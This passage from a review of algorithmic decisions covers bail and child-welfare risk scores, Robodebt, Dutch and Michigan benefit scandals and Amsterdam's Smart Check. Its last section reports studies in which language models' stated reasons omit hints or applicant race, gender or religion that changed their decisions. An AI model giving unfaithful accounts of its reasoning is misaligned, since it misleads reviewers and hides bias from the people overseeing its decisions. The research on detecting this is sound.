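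Their overall conclusion is reasonable, but they are too confident in some of their reasoning. They argue that the Wisconsin trial was reasonably powered and that its null result shows the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The result is evidence against a transformation, at least in Dane County, but the margin of error is wide enough to include effects that would matter to thousands of defendants elsewhere.

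They also say that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on scores, since judges override so many recommendations. But frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias, because a judge who rejects 30% of recommendations could still accept most of the wrong ones. The Kentucky results suggest that judges respond to a recommendation even when it gives them no new information.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States, and that their search was not exhaustive. Most of these tools are simple points-based scores. A more accurate model might lead to different results, or judges might override it just as often.

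### Reports of child abuse and neglect

The evidence on overrides is more favourable in child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. They see a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from county records.

For a time, a software fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault to test whether staff could recognise a bad score. They found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

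This is unusually direct evidence that a reviewer can catch errors. But these scores were wrong because the data were wrong, and staff had their own information about the family. Staff might do less well with a score calculated correctly from a biased record, since nothing in the file would contradict it.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. The gap between the shares of Black and White children whose families were investigated was 9 percentage points, compared with the 20 points it would have been if decisions had followed the score alone. In interviews, staff said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for what the model could not account for.

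The 20-point figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the score decide alone. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that staff made better decisions, since they may have narrowed it by overlooking children in danger rather than by sparing Black families needless investigations. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear-cut than their results on race.

The economists Grimon and Mills ran an experiment with a child protection agency in Colorado to test whether giving staff a risk score helps children. Reports were randomly assigned to have their scores shown to staff or hidden. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff had access to the score. Hospital visits are a better measure than agreement with the score or later contact with the agency, because they do not depend directly on whom the agency chooses to investigate. However, this was one experiment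 with one tool, and it tested the effect of showing staff a score, not the effect of letting them override an automatic decision.

### Which overrides corrected an injustice?

We can learn very little from the number of overrides, since good and bad judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm equally often. The official's knowledge seems to matter more, but extra information helps only officials who can tell which parts of it matter. Staff in Allegheny County had information that could contradict a faulty score, and the better judges seem to have picked out the relevant facts in a report. The weaker judges had the same reports but focused on an address or somebody else's crime.

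The effect of an override also depends on whether the official rejects a harsh recommendation or a lenient one. In Dane County and Allegheny County, the tools were harsh, and officials mostly made more lenient decisions. In Kentucky the tool was lenient, and judges who rejected its recommendations imposed money bail where it had recommended none. Partly for this reason, discretion narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County and opened one in Kentucky. A rule that made all overrides harder would have protected defendants in Kentucky but exposed families in Allegheny County to more investigations.

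When an official overrides a score for a reason other than risk, a useful test is whether officials would state that reason openly and apply it to everyone. Leniency towards young defendants in Virginia passes this test because courts have long defended it publicly, but leniency towards White defendants with high scores fails, even though a judge could give a respectable reason for each decision. To distinguish the two, an agency would need to record the reasons for overrides and check whether the overrides favour one group.

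### What these studies can say about explanations

None of these studies compared officials who had an explanation of the score with officials who had the same score and no explanation.

| Setting | What officials saw | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Scores, recommendation, and the age and record behind them | All of these together, against none |
| Virginia | A tick, with the scoring worksheets attached | Before and after adoption, and either side of the cut-off |
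| Kentucky | A risk level, then also a recommendation | With and without the recommendation |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Scores, recommendation, every input, and other facts | Different judges |
| Allegheny County | A score | Correct and faulty scores, and staff against the score alone |

In three of the five places, officials could see which facts about the person had gone into the score. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city were also trained in the scoring system, yet most of them did worse than the algorithm. Staff in Allegheny County caught faulty scores without such a breakdown. Seeing the inputs was therefore not enough to make overrides accurate, and it was not always necessary. This does not show that explanations are useless, since the places differed in many other ways and the mid-Atlantic judges might have done even worse without the list of inputs.

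Albright's study comes closest to testing how the presentation of a score affects judges, because the advice attached to the score changed while the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Judges' decisions then changed a great deal, so what accompanies a score can matter as well as the score itself. A court could test explanations the way Dane County tested the PSA, by giving the judge the score in every case but the reasons for it only in even-numbered cases.

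## Why did public benefit systems wrong so many people?

A benefit agency can apply the same rule to hundreds of thousands of people within a few years, while a bail judge decides one case at a time. Automated systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan led to false accusations or unlawful debts on a large scale. Amsterdam tried to avoid such a scandal by building a readable model and testing it for bias, but abandoned the model after a pilot.

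| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | MiDAS, Michigan | Smart Check, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was opaque, and to whom? | Legal advice against the method, to the public | The risk model, to parents | The basis of the accusation, to claimants | How fairly the model would treat new applicants, to everyone |
| Where did the injustice arise? | An unlawful rule | Biased selection and harsh repayment demands | Mismatched records treated as fraud | Needless investigations, possibly uneven between groups |
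| Did staff review cases? | Not routinely | Yes, without stopping the harm | Often not | Yes, in several stages |
| Would explaining the model have shown the fault? | Only to someone who knew the law | Only the biased selection | Probably | No |
| What stopped it? | Litigation | Public exposure | Litigation | A city official, after the pilot |

### A readable rule that was unlawful

Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), describes how it worked. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. The government raised a debt against anyone who did not provide enough information.

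Spreading income in this way is known as income averaging. For a full year, the formula is

averaged fortnightly income = yearly income ÷ 26

But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. She correctly reports no income while on benefits.

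| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Deduction from the benefit | $0 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $5,200. The method can also understate a real debt. If she had secretly earned $1,200 a fortnight while on benefits and nothing during the rest of the year, she would owe $6,500, but averaging would put the debt at $2,600.

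Anyone who can divide by 26 can understand this rule, so there is no black box to explain. A counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have had no debt if you had earned $5,200 or less that year," would be correct but could mislead her into thinking the problem was her earnings rather than the method.

The agency would have helped her more by stating plainly that it had divided her yearly income by 26. She could have seen at once that the figure was wrong. She would still have needed pay records to prove it, and she would not have learned that the method was unlawful.

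Officials had been warned about that before the scheme began. According to passages Beach quotes from the Royal Commission's report, government lawyers advised in late 2014 that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might conflict with it. A paper for ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would need to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the government would not change how it assessed income.

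Secrecy about the legal advice therefore mattered more than any opacity in the calculation. Publishing that advice would have given recipients a reason to contest every debt based only on averaging. Many of the relevant documents became public only through the Royal Commission, an inquiry the government set up in 2022.

Appeals helped some individuals but did not stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many decisions, yet the government kept using it against other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the tribunal, government lawyers, the ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have ended the scheme but did not or could not. The scheme ended the same month a class action began.

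Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking money from tax refunds or bank accounts. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records that in 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on income averaging. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the Royal Commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

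The first settlement of the class action, in 2021, paid about $112 million. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second one worth up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 claimants had registered, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Most can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their case, or choose an individual assessment, which may bring more. Services Australia expects payments after individual assessments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026).

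Some recipients had been overpaid. The settlement includes a category for people whose debts, recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered. It was therefore reasonable to ask questions when tax records and reported income did not match. The injustice came from treating the mismatch as proof of a debt when the person did not answer.

### Accusations of fraud in the Netherlands and Michigan

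The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to identify parents who might be defrauding the childcare benefit system. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

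Two faults combined here. First, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which explaining the model could have exposed. The second fault was in how the authority recovered money. For years, it could make parents repay their entire allowance over small mistakes. A parent who received €10,000 but could not document €200 of childcare costs might owe the full €10,000.

No explanation of the risk score would have revealed the repayment rule, because the rule was not part of the model. Removing the model's bias would not have fixed the rule either, because the authority would have selected a different mix of parents and treated them just as harshly.

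Human review did not prevent the harm. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) observes that staff could in theory have filtered out flawed predictions in this and three other Dutch systems, but did not.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in 2013. The system compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated many mismatches as fraud without staff involvement. According to the Pulitzer Center, the state falsely accused 40,000 people.

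As in Australia, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. An employer might report pay by the quarter while the claimant reports it by the week, and even a real error may be honest. Comparing records cannot show that a claimant intended to deceive. A clear notice of the mismatch would probably have let many claimants clear their names, as long as they received it and someone at the agency read their replies. In 2015, after claimants sued, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone.

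### What explanations could have done in Rotterdam

Buszydlik and colleagues use a different Dutch system to examine more closely what explanations could have achieved. Rotterdam used a boosted-tree model with 315 inputs to help choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The model prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city withdrew it in 2021. Journalists later found that it selected people from vulnerable groups, such as single mothers, more often than expected.

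The researchers used a safety engineering method that looks for ways a whole organisation can reach a dangerous state. They mapped the staff, the model and the information that passed between them, and identified five hazards. For each hazard, they asked whether the best imaginable explanation of the model would help.

| Hazard | Example | Could explaining the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Some inputs are subjective or unsuitable for profiling | Not enough, because people must judge which inputs are proper |
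| Staff cannot interpret the results | They miss a bias because they do not know how the model works | Yes, in part |
| Recipients lack information | Nobody tells them that a model selected them | No, the city must first decide to tell them |
| Complaints come too late | People who depend on benefits hesitate to complain, or cannot argue with a model | Yes, if people also get help from staff |
| Repeated investigations | The model selects someone again after an investigation found nothing wrong | No, the city needs a limit on repeat checks |

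Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that explanations could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards. Even these two would be hard to reduce with so many inputs. Staff could check only a small fraction of the 49,455 possible pairs of inputs for ways they might combine to disadvantage a group. When the researchers tried a standard method for producing counterfactual explanations, some of its suggestions required changes to as many as 70 inputs, which no welfare recipient could make.

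The figure of two out of five depends on how one divides up the hazards, and one hazard may cause more harm than the other four combined, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm explanations could prevent. The researchers also worked from public documents, after Rotterdam declined an interview, and some of the hazards are hypothetical. Their specific examples are more persuasive than the total. For instance, a city can stop re-examining people it has just cleared, and seeing this requires no theory of explanation.

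### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019, with these scandals in mind. Caseworkers screen each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that the model could screen applications better than caseworkers, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

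The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model whose separate curves people can inspect. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 received further checks.

There were also several layers of human review. According to the city's public description of the system, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias.

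#### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It showed a bias against people without Dutch citizenship. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
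|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable aim, but the choice affected how serious the problem looked, since non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged on this measure and 1.7 times as likely on the third.

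As in the bank example, the measures conflict because the groups' base rates differ. The table implies that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones needed investigation. These shares depend on the judgement of the city's investigators. If investigators were harsher towards non-Dutch applicants, all the measures except the first would reflect that bias.

#### Correcting the bias

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, of whom 40 needed investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, of whom 60 did. Using a standard form of this technique, known as reweighting, a developer could assign these weights:

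| Group | Needed investigation | Needed none |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted data, both groups need investigation equally often, so the model is less likely to treat inputs associated with nationality as signs of risk.

On the test data, the model had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and the correction made the rates nearly equal. But full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than non-parents, were at an even greater disadvantage after the correction. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken also grew.

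Lighthouse Reports overstates this kind of trade-off by describing it as mathematically guaranteed. The proofs that fairness definitions are incompatible do not show that every improvement on one measure must worsen another.

#### Consulting residents

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and interest group representatives. The council objected to the use of age and other personal data, and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of 1,600 applications would be fraudulent, although the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt.

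In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The city instead removed age and some other inputs, and continued. openresearch.amsterdam, a city platform, calls residents' participation "crucial" to developing the model. The council influenced the design but had no power over whether the city continued, the decision it cared about most. Elected city councillors had little more say at that stage, since officials told them about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

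#### The pilot and its end

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that this led to more investigations, which were about as likely to find a problem as those under the old process. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

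The model probably led to too many investigations because of its training data. More than half of the past cases in that data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people under the old process. A model trained on such data tends to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. The city could have corrected this by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

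The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation suggested that the model did better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' analysis, which used totals supplied by the city. Both comparisons with the old process are weak because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced that process during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

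The city had better grounds for calling the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in six. The evidence would be stronger if the model had wrongly flagged more people, but a pilot of this size could not establish whether the model was biased against small groups.

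In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had recommended this earlier that month. He argued that correcting the bias for one group could leave it in place for narrower groups, such as migrant women. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

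The model's readability made outside scrutiny easier, since journalists could examine it and test it with invented applicants. As with the PSA, they also needed data on real people to see whom the model affected. The human review came too late to prevent some of the harm, because people the city investigated for no reason had already suffered the intrusion, and perhaps a delayed payment, before anyone made a final decision.

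Stopping the pilot did not remove discrimination from the city's welfare system. The city's tests had found that caseworkers, like the pilot's model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, told the Pulitzer Center that going back to the old process, which had its own biases, was also a decision. He has a point, because the city held the model to a standard that its caseworkers had already failed, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. These failures are a reason to correct the old process, but they don't justify running a model that had shown no clear advantage over it.

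### What case reports can show about causes

Investigations like these can establish how a particular harm happened. The Robodebt documents show who knew of the legal problem and when, and the arithmetic shows how averaging created false debts. A single case is also enough to refute a general claim, for example that a readable rule cannot cause mass injustice.

They are much worse at showing how often such harms occur, because people seldom investigate a system that seems to work. Suppose a country has 100 benefit algorithms, of which 20 seriously wrong people. If journalists and courts examine half of the harmful systems but only one in 20 of the others, they will report on ten harmful systems and four sound ones. A reader of those reports would think 71% of the algorithms were harmful, when the true figure is 20%.

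Some collections make this selection explicit. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) studies algorithms that organisations abandoned. It can help explain why systems fail, but not how the failed systems differ from those still in use. If most failed systems lacked proper staff review, that lack might have contributed to their failure, or it might be just as common among systems that caused no scandal.

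Amsterdam is a partial exception, because Lighthouse Reports requested the city's records in January 2023, before anyone knew the results of the pilot. But the journalists were looking for fraud detection systems, which are among the most contentious uses of algorithms in welfare, and Amsterdam is only one case.

Audits not prompted by a scandal would be better evidence. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a Dutch audit of nine government algorithms, found that six did not meet its standards. A system can fail an audit because of poor documentation or security, so failing does not mean that it wronged people. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examines five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of systems in use remain rare.

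Auditors could draw a fairer sample from the Dutch national algorithm register. Buszydlik and colleagues counted 674 entries in it at the end of 2024, including 80 for social welfare, 28 of which were for detecting fraud. Auditors could pick systems at random, check a sample of each one's decisions against the underlying records, and compare the error rates of systems with and without staff review. The register may omit some systems, but auditors would not be selecting systems because of a scandal.

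## Does the comparison change when a language model advises?

The systems discussed so far mostly turn a fixed list of inputs into a score. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, can read the refused woman's whole application, including a letter about her stay in hospital. It can recommend a decision and write a paragraph of reasons. The loan officer can read that paragraph without training, and no analyst has to run LIME or SHAP to produce it.

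The reasons a language model gives are just another output of the model. A SHAP value at least comes from running the model on altered cases, but nothing similar ties a written reason to the decision. Reasons written after the decision cannot have led to it. Many models write out their reasoning first, in a text called a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer, but it may leave out other things that affected it.

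A written reason is faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. A reason can be true and relevant without being faithful. The woman does owe £12,000, but the model might have approved a man with the same debt.

### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

Researchers test faithfulness by altering one thing in the input and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the stated reasons mention the alteration.

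One version of the test adds a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that anyone can download, with hints such as a suggestion that the user favours a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, in which the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the range is too wide to predict how faithful a new model's reasoning will be.

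The rate also differs between a model's reasoning and its final answer. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. A bank that shows its staff only the final answer would therefore hide most acknowledgements from them.

An exam question with a hint is a long way from a loan application. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a similar test on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender. Suppose a bank does this with 1,000 applications (the figures are invented):

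| | Approved with a man's name | Refused with a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with a woman's name | 600 | 25 |
| Refused with a woman's name | 60 | 315 |

The decision changes in 85 cases. A single change proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. But if the name made no difference, changes in each direction should be about equally common. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

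(60 − 25)² ÷ (60 + 25) = 14.4

A figure this high would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. The bank then reads the reasons in the 85 cases. Arcuschin and colleagues call a bias "unverbalized" if the reasons mention the factor in at most 30% of the changed decisions.

In one of their results, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. The reasons it gave cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications, the same debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either judgement would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one version.

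Mentioning a trait does not guarantee fairness either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it described them as irrelevant. The test counts such a statement as a mention, so it would not report a bias involving a trait that the model had called irrelevant.

### Bias that appeared in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest that the candidate was a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

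With a short, generic prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt included details a real employer might add, such as text about company culture from Meta's careers page, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer largely removed this gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective. An employer therefore needs to test the exact prompt it uses and retest after any change.

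These biases consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases in the same direction on the same résumés, but with smaller gaps of 3 to 5 points. However, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five models, most of them older, estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions of matched résumés. Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones used words like "empathetic". Employers therefore cannot assume they know which group a model will favour.

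The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning. For one résumé, from a military IT specialist, the model found the candidate "interview-worthy despite some format issues" under the name Tamika Williams, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for its "outdated resume format".

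### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to race and another that corresponds to gender. For each trait, they did the following at every layer:

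1. They ran the model on short invented texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White people, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. They measured how far along u each group's average lies, and took the midpoint, b.
4. When the model read a résumé, they moved each activation v along u to the midpoint.

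The last step, for one trait, is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the position of v along u. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and both standard deviations are 1. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, which puts the midpoint at 4.5.

Now suppose a résumé produces the activations (7, 6) with a White-sounding name and (4, 2) with a Black-sounding one. These points lie at 9 and 4 along u. The edit moves the first back by 4.5 and the second forward by 0.5, so both end up at (4.3, 2.4) and the rest of the model receives the same input for both names. In practice, names also affect activations in other directions, so the edit may leave some difference.

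The table shows the gaps in interview rates when the prompt includes Meta's text, averaged over the four instructions against discrimination. Positive numbers mean higher rates for Black candidates or women.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 points | −0.6 | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 points | 0.2 | 2.6 points | 0.7 |
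| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 points | 0.5 | 2.0 points | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 points | −0.5 | 0.3 points | −0.5 |

This is a large improvement on race, though the averages make the edit look slightly better than it is. For Gemma-3 12B, the gender gap after the edit was 5.4 points in favour of women with one instruction and 3.2 points in favour of men with another, and these partly cancel out in the average.

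The edit made both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B more equal, but it also changed how many people got interviews. In Mistral, the interview rate for Black candidates fell from about 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates stayed near 34%. In Gemma-3 12B, the rate rose to about 67% for both groups. Nobody knows which candidates would have done the job well, so the experiment cannot show whether the decisions became more accurate. After the edit, the four models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 points lower on a general knowledge test.

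Unlike an explanation, this technical fix acts on the decision itself. The engineer must know in advance which trait should not matter and have example texts labelled by that trait. The engineer also needs access to the model's activations, which a bank renting a closed model over the internet usually lacks. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on open models and only for two races and two genders.

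The same edit has an advantage over deleting inputs one by one, however, because the engineer does not need a list of proxies. When résumés signalled race only through an alumni group at a historically Black or a mainly White university, the edit still reduced the largest average gap from 7.6 points to about 2 points or less.

But somebody has to suspect a bias before an engineer can remove it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, a bias few engineers would have thought to look for. Someone also has to judge whether a trait is relevant to the decision, since fluent English may matter for a call-centre job but is a poor reason to grant a loan.

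### People who follow a biased recommendation

Even if a model remains biased, a reviewer might correct for the bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates, two White and two from another racial group, had résumés matched for quality, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations, some of which were biased.

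These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

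Participants reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly. By contrast, the European hiring and banking professionals chose the applicant with the much better grade only about 55% of the time. Professional experience may explain some of the difference, but the design probably matters too. Because the four candidates were equally good, participants had no merit-based reason to reject the advice and may have used it to break a tie. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people adopt a model's bias when candidates are closely matched, but weaker evidence about cases where a candidate's file contradicts the model's advice.

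Three things seemed to reduce compliance, none of them by much or reliably:

- When the bias was extreme, participants departed from it about 10% to 15% of the time.
- Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes. Selection of some candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job then rose by up to 13%, but no direct comparison between the groups was statistically significant.
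- People who considered the recommendations unimportant mostly resisted an extreme bias that matched common stereotypes, which shifted their choices by only 4 points. An extreme bias in the opposite direction shifted them by 49 points.

People may find it easier to recognise a familiar prejudice than a new one. That would be a problem with language models, whose biases do not always follow the usual pattern. But this last result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a proper test.

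Evidence from real recruitment is harder to get. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on Wilson's study, calls access to real hiring data "almost impossible". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters, is more encouraging. The candidates recruiters contacted with the help of AI recommendations had a more even gender balance than those they found alone (0.854 against 0.813, on a scale where higher is fairer). Recruiters' own searches were also fairer after they had seen the recommendations. The influence that leads people to adopt a biased model's preferences can apparently also lead them to choose more evenly when the recommendations are balanced. However, the study covers AI recommendations in general, not language models that give reasons.

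### Whether fluent reasons make reviewers more critical

The recommendations in Wilson's experiment came without written reasons. Other researchers have studied what such reasons add, though not with biased recommendations.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw its written explanation. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation, but they were no more accurate. Further analysis suggested that they followed both right and wrong predictions more often. Explanations written to persuade did no better, and extremely persuasive ones slowed people down.

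In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
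| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

These figures do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the model's reasoning significantly increased misplaced trust. The full reasoning helped people accept right answers and made no difference to how they judged wrong ones. On wrong answers, people did slightly worse when shown reasons for one side only, and best when shown reasons for both sides. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point improvement of two-sided reasons over no explanation could easily be due to chance. The idea deserves a larger trial because it is easy to apply. A bank could have its model write the case against each refusal as well.

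Other work suggests why one-sided reasons so rarely make people critical. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a helpful track record made a language model, but not a human adviser, more persuasive. If this holds in offices, staff may find it hardest to overrule a good model in the few cases where it is wrong.

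### Which earlier findings carry over

The case for testing decisions directly is even stronger when a language model advises. Changing a name and running the model again does not require trusting the reasons it gives, and has exposed biases that those reasons left out. The finding that explanations increase agreement more than they improve judgement also seems to hold, at least for lay people.

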